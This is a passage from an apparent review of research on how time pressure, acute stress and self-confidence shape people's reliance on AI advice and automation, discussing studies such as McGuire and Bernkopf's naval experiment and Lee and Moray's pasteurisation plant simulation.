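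Under time pressure, people over-relied on the AI more, but they also benefited more from it on average. Time pressure lowered scores by 0.15 without AI and by only 0.03 when the AI's advice came first. Hurried people who got early advice scored slightly above the AI's average of 0.70, so many of them must have corrected some of its mistakes. The over-reliance figures alone would give the false impression that time pressure made the AI more dangerous.

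Early advice also saved time. At the average speeds in the table, a hurried person would earn about 22 points in 20 minutes with early advice and about 17 if she had to answer before seeing it. Whether the extra points justify the extra over-reliance depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A wrong prescription scored no points in this task, where the patients were imaginary aliens, but it could seriously harm a real patient.

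Longer work may follow a similar pattern. Jiayin Zhi, a doctoral student at the University of Chicago, presented an experiment in 2026 in which people wrote an argumentative essay from a set of source documents. In her pilot studies, the task took about 20 minutes. Fu, writing for the university's computer science department, reports that Zhi gave some people 10 minutes and others 30. Some could use a chatbot throughout, others only in the first or last third of the time, and others not at all.

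With 10 minutes to write, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who got it late or never. With 30 minutes, they wrote worse ones. Even with the extra time, people who started with the chatbot added few arguments of their own, while those who started alone added many more. Early advice may therefore help people who would otherwise not finish, but hold back people who have time to think for themselves.

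### When the time is cut

Psychologists would explain much of this by anchoring, the tendency for the first number or answer a person considers to pull her final judgement towards it. On one common account, she adjusts from that anchor until she is satisfied or runs out of time, so a deadline that stops her early leaves her closer to the anchor.

On this account, a deadline should make people rely on AI more when they see its advice first and less when they have already formed their own estimate. Suppose a pathologist would estimate 40% on her own, the AI estimates 60%, and she would settle on 50% with plenty of time to weigh both. Suppose also that she closes half of the remaining gap to 50% every five seconds, and that she has only five seconds. If she starts from the AI's 60%, she will reach 55% in that time, which gives the advice a weight of 0.75. If she starts from her own 40%, she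 will reach 45%, which gives it a weight of 0.25. With unlimited time, the weight would be 0.5 either way.

Two experiments with the public fit both halves of the prediction. Mastrianni and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people first saw an AI's prediction of a student's performance. When people had more time, their own answers moved further from the AI's incorrect predictions.

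Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, studied the opposite order, in which people first answered a spatial reasoning or counting problem alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and gave a final answer. The researchers varied the time for each stage separately. People were less likely to follow the suggestion when they had less time after seeing it. They generally stuck to their first answers, as the trauma providers did.

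Cutting the time before the first answer had less consistent effects, which Cao and colleagues found depended on the task. People who see a problem only briefly may form weaker opinions and give them up more easily. This would explain why people in the face-matching experiment switched more often after seeing the faces for only 2 seconds, even though they had unlimited time to consider the advice. It may also explain why over-reliance rose slightly when Swaroop's participants answered first. Their timer shortened both stages, and the effects of shortening each could have partly cancelled out.

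The order of advice does not fully explain whether hurried people rely on it more. In the 2021 luggage-screening experiment, people saw the aid's answer before the bag, yet a shorter time limit did not make them depend on it more. The aid raised many false alarms, and people may be less likely to start from an answer they have good reason to doubt.

The most consistent result is that hurried people use advice more when they have it from the start and it is reasonably good. In the pathology and alien experiments, time pressure also reduced accuracy less when people had advice than when they had none, although the pathology result could be due to chance. Time pressure has a less predictable effect on how many correct judgements bad advice overturns. That number stayed the same among the pathologists, but among people solving puzzles, agreement with the AI's poor answers rose sharply.

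Whether professionals see an AI's advice before forming their own judgment often depends on the job. An AI program can analyse a tissue slide before the pathologist opens it, so a heavy caseload will probably push her towards the program's estimate. In a trauma room, as Mastrianni and colleagues point out, the AI receives most of its information at the same time as the team or later. Doctors there may have chosen a treatment before any reliable advice is ready, and hurrying would then make them more likely to stick with their first impression.

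## Does acute stress change reliance when there is no deadline?

A control-room operator may have all the time she wants to read an instrument and still be stressed because an inspector is standing behind her. Researchers often predict that she will rely on an automated aid more than she would if she were calm. They argue that stress hormones weaken deliberate thought, so she is less able to work out an answer herself and accepts the aid's answer instead. They also expect her to pay less attention to how the aid's answers turn out, so if it is less reliable than she expected, she will keep relying on it for longer.

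The second step is the weakest. As with deadlines, the effect may depend on when the advice arrives. If she has already formed a view, stress could just as easily make her stick to that view.

### Eighty people and two AI partners

In *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, McGuire and Bernkopf (2023) tested the prediction directly. They recruited 80 people at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, 75 of them on active military duty and 63 men. Thirty-nine took the Trier test, and the other 41 took a placebo version of the same length.

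Participants then predicted the next number in a sequence of 1s, 2s and 3s, 100 times. Each time, they gave an answer, saw an AI partner's answer and made a final choice. One partner was right 90% of the time and the other 60%, and the two alternated every ten trials. The researchers had told participants that both were right about 90% of the time, so participants had to discover that one was much worse. Everyone earned $0.40 for each correct answer, but only half of the participants knew about the payment.

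The stress procedure worked. In the last two saliva samples, cortisol was 0.84 and 0.96 standard deviations higher in the stressed group than in the placebo group. Anxiety rose only in the stressed group, by nearly 10 points.

Stress had no reliable overall effect on reliance, which McGuire and Bernkopf measured as how often people switched to the partner's answer when it differed from their own. Participants relied more on the better partner whether or not they were stressed.

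This doesn't rule out a modest effect in either direction. COVID closures kept the sample smaller than planned, and with groups this size, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. It would usually miss an effect of 0.2, roughly the size that Shields and colleagues found for working memory. Participants had also done 20 practice trials with each partner before the stress began. If the partners were as reliable in practice as they were later, people could have started learning which one to follow while still calm.

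### The result in 31 men

When McGuire and Bernkopf analysed the men separately, they found that among those who did not know about the money, stressed men relied less on the 90% partner, by 0.81 standard deviations (p = 0.034). Among men who knew about the money, stress made no reliable difference. In the abstract, they write that stress affected reliance on the better partner, but they found this only in the analysis of men.

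That analysis is weak evidence. The comparison involved only 31 men, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.1 to 1.5 standard deviations. McGuire and Bernkopf looked at the men separately when their results differed from those of the whole sample, which makes chance findings more likely to receive attention. An effect of stress among the men could also have appeared in any of four comparisons, because there were two partners, each with and without known pay. If stress had no effect, four independent comparisons would still produce at least one result below p = 0.05 about 19% of the time.

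The researchers had set out the main question in advance in *The Effect of Stress on Reliance Decisions* (2019), which describes the plan to vary stress, motivation and the aid's reliability. Its summary does not mention sex differences. The 2023 paper lists them among its aims, but its sample had only 17 women, too few to compare the sexes. So the result gives no reason to think stress affects men's reliance differently from women's.

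Even if the effect is real, it contradicts the prediction, because the stressed men followed the aid less. Poor learning doesn't explain it well either. A man who had learned nothing about the partners would still believe both were right 90% of the time, and would probably follow both often. A man who had come to see both as equally mediocre should have followed the worse one more, but reliance on the worse partner stayed between 51% and 60% in every condition.

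Relying less on the better partner would have lowered the men's accuracy. Participants disagreed with their partners on 56% of trials, which suggests that they were right about half the time on their own. This assumes that when a person and a partner were both wrong, they chose the same wrong number half the time. By the earlier formula for final accuracy, each 10-percentage-point drop in reliance on the 90% partner would then lower accuracy by about 4 points.

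By the same reasoning, most people should have followed even the 60% partner more often. Someone who is right half the time does best by always following a partner that is right 60% of the time, unless she can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. McGuire and Bernkopf instead treat reliance of 51% to 60% as matching that partner's reliability.

Decision times also fit the prediction poorly. Stressed people who knew about the money took longer to overrule a partner than to follow it, which the researchers interpret as a sign of more deliberate thought. But final choices took only a little over a second on average, so the delay may just have been hesitation about disagreeing.

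### Higher trust without more reliance

Stressed participants reported more trust in both partners at the end of the experiment (p = 0.009), although McGuire and Bernkopf had expected stress to leave trust unchanged. The participants' choices showed no sign that stress made them rely on machines too much, but someone who saw only their questionnaire answers might have concluded that it did.

Participants also played a game in which they could invest money in each partner for a possible share of the proceeds. In the stressed group, people who invested more in the better partner also tended to rely on it more (a correlation of 0.29), but the two were not reliably related in the other group (0.12). With about 40 people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap that size, so this doesn't show that stress makes people act more on their trust.

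Stress doesn't seem to raise trust in general. *To trust, or not to trust?* reports that acute stress lowered trust overall in a similar game between people, although players with stronger bodily reactions tended to trust more.

In *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments*, Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues (2025) propose an AI system that would detect a user's stress through sensors and offer calming explanations early, because they expect stress to reduce trust. They cite earlier studies that link stress to lower trust, but their paper contains no experiment. If stress sometimes raises trust, as it did in the naval experiment, reassuring a stressed user could make her trust the system too much.

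### Following a robot through smoke

An experiment with a staged fire seems to support the prediction much more strongly. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how Paul Robinette, an engineer at the institute, and his colleagues asked 42 volunteers, mostly students, to follow a guide robot to a conference room. For some of them, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. Once the volunteers were in the conference room with the door closed, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When they opened the door, the robot directed them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked exit they had come in through.

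*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* reports that all 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although it had just guided half of them badly. The other 16 volunteers took part in follow-up trials with worse failures. In some of these, an experimenter had said the robot was broken, and in others it pointed towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Research & Development World reports that 37 of all 42 volunteers followed the robot, while three left by the marked exit and two waited, so 11 of the 16 in the follow-up trials did.

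The researchers varied how well the robot behaved, but exposed everyone to the smoke and the alarm. No group made the same choice in a calm building, so the experiment can't show that danger made people follow the robot more. The institute's account also mentions no measurement of stress. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers considered whether volunteers knew they were safe, followed the robot to be polite, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment.

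Smoke and an alarm don't always cause acute stress, even in a real fire. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) notes that people tend to form crowds and follow them in a calm, orderly way. Other experiments found that people tend to follow a crowd rather than a robot, so the volunteers might have ignored the robot if they had seen other people walking towards the marked exit.

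Robinette and his colleagues suggest that the robot became an authority figure in "the time pressure of an emergency". If so, feeling rushed could explain the result without any effect of fear. They also point out that people in computer simulations, without a realistic emergency, did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) used a simulation of this kind, in which people chose whether to let a robot guide them through a virtual maze. This contrast fits the idea that danger makes people overlook a robot's mistakes. But a robot in a hallway differs from one on a screen in many other ways, and may be harder to ignore.

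### Risk and workload

Risk can also make people rely on automation less. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) had 40 people use an automated car in a driving simulator. The car drove itself on a highway, and the drivers could watch videos but remained responsible for safety. The first drive was in sunshine. In the second, it rained heavily, the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times, and the researchers told the drivers that half their pay depended on how well they drove.

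| | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Times the driver took over | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Share of time spent looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

Ebinger and colleagues reasonably conclude that drivers respond appropriately to risk, but the swerves were also a sign that the automation was working badly, which would lead even a calm driver to trust it less. The researchers asked about trust and recorded where drivers looked, but report no measure of stress. The high-risk drive always came second, which they argue would have worked against their result, because people usually trust automation more as they use it.

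Other experiments on risk have found the opposite. In 2012, Lyons and Stokes found that when a person and an automated system gave conflicting advice, participants relied more on the automation in riskier scenarios. The effect of risk on reliance may depend on whether the danger gives people reason to doubt the automation, as a swerving car does, or comes from elsewhere.

A 2020 experiment at Old Dominion University in Virginia varied both risk and workload. Forty people used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while they watched four engine gauges. A warning system helped them with the gauges, but 30% of its warnings were false. The target was harder to control in one session than in the other. The experimenters told half of the participants that they would have to stay longer if they performed badly, but never carried out this threat.

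The warning made people feel more at risk, but they rated their workload about the same in both sessions. People who had not received the warning trusted the system's performance less in the harder session than in the easier one (42.8 against 46.3), while those who had received it trusted it more (48.5 against 45.2). The evidence for this reversal was moderate, and neither difference was convincing by itself. The warning had no clear effect on how people responded to the system or how much they looked at the gauges. The prospect of a longer session is more of a nuisance than a threat, and the experimenters measured perceived risk and workload but not stress.

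Findings on workload alone also conflict. Biros, Daly and Gunsch (2004) reported that people with a higher workload relied on automation more, while Karpinsky and colleagues (2018) found that a more demanding task lowered trust. In *Number of interrupting events influences response time in multitasking*, Sato, Jackson and Yamani (2024) found that the number of interruptions affected how quickly people responded but not how much they trusted the automation.

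The best behavioural support for the prediction comes from an experiment with noise. In the early 2010s, researchers trained 60 people for four hours to run a simulated industrial process, then tested them for another four hours in both noise and quiet. They chose higher levels of automation in noise, which helped protect their performance. Noise can make it hard to concentrate even when people don't feel threatened, so the participants may have been responding to the extra effort rather than to stress. Either way, relying more on the automation seems to have been a sensible way to cope.

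### Testing stress and deadlines separately

McGuire and Bernkopf wanted an experiment without a deadline because Rice and Keller had found in 2009 that people relied on automation more under time pressure. That could have happened because people felt stressed or because they had too little time to check the aid. An earlier warning might solve the problem if the cause is lack of time, but if the cause is stress, an operator with plenty of time could still make the same mistakes.

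Stress can also create time pressure. Doroc and colleagues found that students with higher cortisol experienced time pressure more often, possibly because stressed people work more slowly and run out of time on tasks they could normally finish. Pursuit's *Stressed and rushed?*, the team's account of the experiment for a general audience, states that stress had little or no effect on the quality of decisions unless it was combined with time pressure. An experiment that imposes a threat and a deadline together can't separate the effects of stress from those of time pressure.

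McGuire and Bernkopf's experiment appears to be the only published one that induced acute stress without a deadline, confirmed the stress with cortisol and recorded whether people followed an aid. Related work in driving lacks at least one of these features. *A dataset on the physiological state and behavior of drivers* (2023) describes an experiment that created social stress by putting a stranger in an automated car with the driver, but it was designed to test whether meditation reduced the effects of that stress. *Scared to Trust?* (2020) examined whether anxiety predicts trust in automated driving, but it measured people's existing anxiety rather than inducing it, and anxious people may differ from calm ones in other ways that affect trust.

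Creating stress in an automated car may also be difficult. *Sensitivity of Physiological Measures of Acute Driver Stress*, a meta-analysis, found that stressors clearly affected drivers' bodies in manual driving (0.47 standard deviations) but had no reliable effect in automated driving (0.09). Only three studies covered automated driving, so more evidence could change this result. Robotics researchers have built a virtual-reality simulation of an active shooter, where they can use changes in pupil size to check whether people are aroused while they deal with a robot.

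A decisive experiment would assign people to four conditions: neither stress nor a deadline, stress alone, a deadline alone, and both. It would need to:

- **Check the stress** with cortisol and anxiety ratings, and test reliance both soon after the stressor begins and at the cortisol peak.
- **Measure unaided accuracy** in every condition.
- **Count switches to right and wrong advice separately**, using one aid that is better than the person and one that is worse.
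- **Vary the order of advice**, to find out whether stress makes people accept the aid's answer or whichever answer they considered first.

It would also need far more participants. An experiment with about 350 people would have an 80% chance of detecting an overall effect of stress of 0.3 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.3 between the effect of stress with a deadline and its effect without one would take about 1,400 people, or fewer if each person worked under both time conditions. The standard Trier test would be very slow at this scale, so laboratories would probably have to share the work or use the group version.

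## Why does low self-confidence push people towards automation?

Stress might also affect reliance indirectly, by making people doubt themselves. An operator who thinks she runs a process well by hand has little reason to hand it over, even to an automatic controller she trusts. If an alarm or a critical supervisor makes her doubt her own ability, she may start to see the same controller as the safer choice. There is fairly good evidence that less confident people use automation more, but very little that stress makes people less confident.

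### The pasteurisation plant

The best-known evidence comes from the early 1990s, when John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a computer simulation of a pasteurisation plant. The operators could use each of the plant's three controllers automatically or take over by hand. As they worked, they rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control.

The experimenters introduced faults that made the plant deliver more or less than it was set to. *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (Raeth and Reising, 1998), a US Air Force report that adapts the results for pilots, gives the average fault sizes as 15, 20, 30 and 35%. With a 20% fault, a pump set to 100 units would deliver roughly 80 or 120.

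Raeth and Reising also reproduce the equation that Lee and Moray fitted to the trust ratings, which ran from 1 to 10. With its coefficients multiplied out and rounded, it is

trust now = 0.57 × last trust − 0.74 × fault now + 0.30 × last fault + 0.062 × performance now − 0.013 × last performance

"Last" means one trial earlier, performance runs from 0 to 100, and the four fault sizes count as 1, 2, 3 and 4. Operators' trust fell quickly when a fault appeared but did not fully recover as soon as it had gone. For example, if the largest fault appears for a single trial and performance holds steady, trust drops by about 3 points at once, is still half a point down on the next trial, and then recovers gradually. If the fault stays, trust settles about 4 points lower.

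Trust alone did not explain how operators used the automation. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports that trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias together accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in use of the three automatic controllers. A further experiment with different faults gave the same pattern. These figures are high for psychology, but they are partly due to the individual biases. A model that includes an operator's lasting preference for manual control will predict her choices fairly well even if her ratings of trust and self-confidence never change.

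Researchers usually summarise Lee and Moray's 1994 journal article by saying that operators chose automation when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves.

### Trust minus self-confidence

A simple formula shows how such a comparison could work. The formula and its numbers are illustrative and do not come from the plant data:

chance of choosing automation = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8(T − S)))

T is trust in the automation and S is self-confidence, both on a 10-point scale. When they are equal, an operator has a 50% chance of choosing automation. If her trust is 6 and her self-confidence is 8, the chance is 17%. If her self-confidence then falls to 5 while her trust stays at 6, the chance rises to 69%.

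An observer couldn't tell from her choices alone that her self-confidence had fallen, because raising her trust in the automation from 6 to 9 while her self-confidence stayed at 8 would also give 69%. The observer would probably conclude that she had come to trust the automation more. The two cases call for different remedies. A more accurate account of the automation's weaknesses would help an operator who trusts it too much, but would do little for one who has lost confidence in herself.

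Individual bias can be added as a constant, b:

chance of choosing automation = 1 / (1 + exp(−(0.8(T − S) + b)))

With trust still at 6, three operators with different leanings would respond to the same loss of confidence like this:

| Operator's leaning | Chance when self-confidence is 8 | Chance when it is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (b = 0) | 17% | 69% |
| Towards manual control (b = −2) | 3% | 23% |
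| Towards automation (b = 2) | 60% | 94% |

All three operators become more likely to use the automation, but only the one with no leaning changes what she usually does. Averaging across a mixed group would give a moderate effect that describes few operators in the group well.

### Operators who kept manual control too long

Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, also report a result that the comparison of trust and self-confidence does not predict. When a disturbance made manual control of the plant difficult, very few operators switched to automatic control, and some kept manual control until the plant failed catastrophically. When a fault disabled automatic control instead, operators did switch to manual.

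Engaging the automation took as many keystrokes as giving a manual command, so effort can't explain the difference. Lee and Moray conclude that operators were biased towards persisting with manual control.

This doesn't fit well with the idea that lost confidence drives people to automation. Operators whose manual control is failing should be losing confidence, yet most of these operators stayed in manual control. Perhaps they lost confidence too slowly, thought the next adjustment would solve the problem, or were held back by a stronger effect of inertia. In the table above, b can also represent a pull towards the mode the operator is already using. An operator in manual control would then have only a 23% chance of switching after her confidence fell from 8 to 5, while one already using the automation would have a 94% chance of staying with it.

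In comments that Raeth and Reising report, Victor Riley suggested a reason for the asymmetry. If a pilot can do a task by hand, automation mainly saves her effort. Its failure then matters more to her than its recovery, so she will be quick to turn it off and slow to turn it back on.

People may not generally prefer manual control, though. In *Revisiting human-machine trust*, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated a related pasteuriser experiment by Muir and Moray (1996). The undergraduates in the 2021 study used automatic control more than manual, the opposite of the original result. People who have grown up with automation may be more inclined to use it from the start, although students also differ between universities.

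Lee found that people's biases in the plant matched their general attitudes towards automation, so these were probably lasting preferences rather than random variation. A recent driving experiment suggests that people may also weigh different factors when deciding whether to use automation. In *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2025) fitted a separate model to each of 16 drivers in a simulator with construction zones along the route. In the model, a driver uses the automation when her trust is high enough, the risk seems low enough or her workload is heavy enough, and each driver has her own cut-offs. Trust, perceived risk or both determined the choice for most of the drivers, and workload mattered for only one. The model left out self-confidence, so it can't show how many drivers would have responded to it.

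The plant's operators were also inexperienced, and Riley pointed out that the simulation ran much more slowly than military flying. An experienced pilot with only seconds to act may not compare herself with the autopilot.

### Confidence and AI advice

The same association appears in newer experiments with very different aids. In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered a problem, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and then saw an AI's answer. They adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence was lowest and 35.9% when it was highest. Each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75).

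That effect is large, but weaker than in the worked example. A fall in self-confidence from 8 to 5 on a 10-point scale covers a third of the range. At the rate in this experiment, it would roughly double the odds of following the AI, raising a 17% chance to about 29%, rather than to the 69% in that example.

The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and they did not experimentally vary people's confidence. People usually feel less sure about problems they get wrong, so some of the association may come from the difficulty of the problems. If so, the participants' behavior would be sensible, because they would be taking advice mainly when they needed it.

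Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) studied a more open-ended task in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*. In early 2024 they asked 200 people in the United States to plan four events, such as a camping trip and a team-building day. Before planning each one, people rated their confidence in themselves and in generative AI. They could then press a button for advice that the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT.

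People asked for advice on 81% of the events. A rise of one standard deviation in confidence in the AI multiplied the odds of asking by about 5, and the same rise in self-confidence divided them by about 5. The effect of one kind of confidence did not reliably depend on the level of the other. These results roughly fit the trust-minus-confidence formula, although a standard deviation may not be the same number of points on both scales.

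Colombatto and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Chong and colleagues as suggesting that self-confidence may contribute more to reliance than confidence in the AI does. Colombatto and colleagues' own figures don't show this difference. Which kind of confidence matters more may depend on the task and on how much people already know about the aid. For example, someone planning a dinner with an AI she has never used has little basis for trusting it, but she can usually judge her own ability from dinners she has planned before.

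Self-confidence had much less effect on how people used the advice once they had it. Colombatto and colleagues scored each plan from 0 to 1 on how closely it resembled the AI's text. A rise of one standard deviation in self-confidence lowered this score by only 0.03. More than half of the plans written with advice scored above 0.8, so the main decision seems to have been whether to ask for advice.

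Asking for advice had mixed results. Plans written with advice covered 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for plans written without it. But the researchers had secretly removed one important step from each piece of advice. Only 15% of plans written with advice included that step, compared with 30% of those written without advice. This looks like an omission error. However, people chose whether to ask, so those who didn't may have been better planners to begin with.

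### Harder tasks and felt difficulty

If people compare themselves with the automation, a harder task should increase reliance only when it makes them doubt themselves. Patton examined this in three experiments at Colorado State University, reported in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023).

In the first study, people managed a simulated warehouse with a lighter or heavier workload. Those who trusted the automation more and had less self-confidence used it more. The heavier workload did not increase its use, but it did not lower self-confidence either, so this result fits the idea that people weigh their trust in the automation against their confidence in themselves.

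In the second experiment, people identified hostile ships at four levels of difficulty. Their use of automation differed between the easiest and hardest levels, so a large enough change in difficulty does seem to affect it. Because Patton collected ratings of trust and self-confidence only at the end, we can't tell whether self-confidence fell as the task became harder.

Patton's third experiment used the same task to compare how difficult it was with how difficult people thought it was. Perceived workload influenced how much people used the automation, as did changes in the gap between their trust in it and their self-confidence. A supervisor who knows only that a shift was busy may therefore struggle to predict who will rely on the automation, because when two operators face the same number of ships, only one may feel that she is losing track.

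Feeling overloaded and feeling incompetent are different reasons to use an aid. An expert who is sure she could do either of two tasks may hand one to an aid because she can't do both at once. Patton's results suggest that people use aids for both reasons, so an experimenter who measures only one may attribute the other's effect to it.

### Does stress lower self-confidence?

Reliance on an aid depends on people's confidence in the task that the aid could take over, and stress may not lower that particular confidence. Few people would come out of the Trier test, a stress test that includes public speaking, feeling more capable. But they might lose confidence in public speaking and still be just as confident in reading a gauge.

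*Self-Knowledge Dim-Out* (2015), which researchers might cite here, did not test whether low self-confidence pushes people towards automation. Reyes, Silva and colleagues gave 120 students in Chile the Trier stress test and measured their cortisol. A year later they brought back 27 of them: nine whose cortisol had been high after the test, nine in the middle and nine low. A computer briefly showed each student two sets of striped patches, one after the other. The student said which set contained a patch with stronger contrast, then rated how sure she was, from a guess to complete certainty. Each student did this 320 times.

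The students' accuracy averaged 83% and their confidence averaged 84%, so they were well calibrated overall. Neither measure differed reliably between the three groups, so students with strong stress responses were no less sure of themselves.

The two groups did differ in how well students' confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. If we picked one right answer and one wrong answer at random from a student in the low-cortisol group, she would have been more confident in the right one about 78% of the time. In the high-cortisol group, the figure was about 68%, where 50% would mean that her confidence was no better than chance at telling the two apart.

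Reyes and colleagues conclude that stress makes people worse at judging whether their own answers are right. That may be correct, but they did not assign anyone to be stressed. The only deliberate stressor on the second occasion was mild. Halfway through, the experimenter came in and told the student there was a problem with her responses. Anxiety rose by similar amounts in all three groups. People who react strongly to stress may be poorer judges of their own answers even when they are calm. Reyes and colleagues consider this less likely, because the groups had similar scores for general anxiety and the high-cortisol group's heart rate varied more during the first half of the task. With nine people in each group, the study could also have missed a moderate difference in average confidence.

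Losing this kind of insight, unlike losing confidence, would not necessarily make a person follow an aid more often, but it would make her worse at choosing when to follow it. Take the earlier example of a person who is right 80% of the time and an aid that is right 90% of the time. Out of 100 cases, they disagree in 26, where the aid is right in 18 and she is right in 8. Suppose she tends to be less confident when she is wrong, so she follows the aid in 80% of the disagreements where she is wrong and only 40% of those where she is right. She then follows it in about 18 of the 26 disagreements and gets 91 of the 100 cases right. If her confidence were unrelated to whether she was right, and she followed the aid just as often, she would get 87 right.

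She relies on the aid as much as before but makes nearly 50% more errors. An experimenter who measured only how often people followed the aid would report that stress had no effect.

The evidence for each step is therefore uneven:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Less confident people use automation more | Shown as an association in several tasks |
| Stress makes people worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones | Suggested by 27 people grouped by an earlier cortisol response |
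| Stress lowers confidence in the task itself | Inferred; Reyes and colleagues found no difference |
| Stress increases reliance by lowering confidence | Inferred from the steps above |

The naval experiment by McGuire and Bernkopf doesn't fill the gap, because stress raised trust but not reliance. If people act on trust minus self-confidence, the stressed participants' self-confidence would have had to rise too, whereas the stress explanation requires it to fall. The trust ratings, given at the end, may also have had little to do with participants' earlier choices.

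Deadlines may be a more plausible cause of lost confidence than threats, because deadlines make people less accurate and people may notice their errors. If they do, their loss of confidence would be justified.

### Using an aid also changes confidence

Relying on automation can also affect self-confidence. Someone who lets an aid do the work may lose confidence because she no longer practises, or gain it because the results are good and she takes some of the credit.

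Colombatto and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with 300 people, randomly choosing who received the AI's advice. Those who received it ended up more confident in both the AI and themselves. The random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause and effect than their first experiment, in which people who declined advice gained more self-confidence than those who asked for it. Finishing a task alone may have raised their confidence, or people who were about to do well may have been the ones who declined.

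How confident the aid sounds also matters. In a randomised experiment, Li, Yang and colleagues (*As Confidence Aligns*, 2025) found that people's self-confidence moved towards the confidence an AI expressed. The change could last after the AI was no longer involved. It was smaller when people learned straight away whether each decision had been correct, presumably because this gave them a better way to judge themselves.

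Comparing trust with self-confidence can miss a change that raises both. Suppose an AI that always sounds certain raises a person's trust from 6 to 8 and her self-confidence from 5 to 7. The gap is still one point, so the formula still gives a 69% chance of using the AI. Her behaviour looks the same, although she may now overestimate both the AI and herself. If the AI then became unavailable, she would carry on alone with more confidence than her ability warrants.

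The review *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) calls this transfer of confidence a robust mechanism. Its evidence is mainly the experiment by Li and colleagues and one by Klingbeil, Gruetzner and Schreck, who found that merely knowing advice came from an AI could make people rely on it too much in risky decisions. This second finding concerns reliance on the AI more than self-confidence, so "robust" seems premature.

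Whether an aid makes people overconfident or underconfident may depend on what it takes over. *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration* reports an experiment in which people made diagnostic decisions with different kinds of AI support. Those who worked without help judged their own accuracy best. People whose AI helped with judgement became overconfident, while those whose AI helped with both memory and judgement became underconfident.

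The underconfident group is the more worrying one for designers of highly automated workplaces. An operator who hands over most of a task may come to doubt that she could do it, and then hand over more. This experiment was too short to show such a spiral, but it would produce the same association between low confidence and high reliance that researchers have taken as a sign that doubt comes before reliance.

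The timing of confidence ratings helps to show whether confidence affected reliance on automation or reliance affected confidence. Colombatto and colleagues asked about confidence before each choice, so the choice could not have affected the rating, although advice on earlier events could have. In Patton's second experiment, people rated their confidence only afterwards, so the ratings may have reflected how much they had used the automation. The repeated ratings in Lee's pasteurisation plant study can show whether confidence changed before behaviour did, but something else, such as a fault, might have changed both.

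Reliance can also change while self-confidence stays the same. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), some participants used an AI that gave advice on some questions and abstained on others. People who considered themselves less expert then accepted its advice less often, although abstention did not measurably change participants' confidence in their own answers. These people may have taken the abstentions as a sign that the AI was limited.

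### Monitoring by pilots who doubt themselves

Low confidence might affect how carefully people watch automation as well as whether they turn it on. NASA researcher Lawrence Prinzel tested this in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (2002) with 30 people, most of them student pilots. He had them watch a screen for rare signals, then asked how capable they felt of that kind of work, which psychologists call self-efficacy. He split them into a more confident half and a less confident half. The two halves had detected the signals about equally well, so they differed much more in confidence than in measured skill.

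The participants then did three tasks at once, modelled on flying: keeping a drifting circle centred with a joystick, managing fuel and watching four gauges. Automation corrected most of the gauge faults, and the participants had to catch the rest. When the work became heavy, they could also hand the joystick task to the automation.

| | More confident | Less confident |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to faults the automation missed (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.89 | 0.74 |
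| Handed over the joystick task under heavy workload | 0% | 87% |

The less confident group used the automation far more and caught fewer of its failures. But they monitored it poorly only when its reliability stayed constant at 87.5%. When its reliability alternated between 87.5% and 56%, they did not differ reliably from the confident group. Low self-confidence did not stop them from monitoring automation that often failed, which agrees with Lee's finding that operators in the pasteurisation plant checked automation more often when they distrusted it.

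Prinzel argues that self-efficacy has both benefits and drawbacks. The confident pilots monitored better, but none of them handed over the joystick task, even when the workload was high, and they rated that workload as much heavier. He also writes that the less confident group did better under heavy workload because handing over the joystick task freed their attention for the gauges. That is plausible, but he doesn't report separate monitoring scores for heavy and light workload, and the two groups managed their fuel equally well.

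The experiment can't prove that confidence caused these differences, since Prinzel measured confidence but didn't change it. The unconfident half may also have been more anxious or less interested in flying, which could explain the differences. Each half had only 15 people, so 87% is 13 people.

### When deferring is the right response

Low self-confidence is sometimes accurate. A trainee who knows she is worse than the aid should usually follow it, just as less experienced pathologists gave more weight to an AI's tumour estimates. Reliance goes wrong when people overestimate or underestimate their own ability.

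Suppose an aid is right 70% of the time, and each person either always follows it or always ignores it, depending on whether she thinks she is better:

| Real accuracy | What she believes | What she does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Follows the aid | 70% |
| 50% | 80% | Ignores the aid | 50% |
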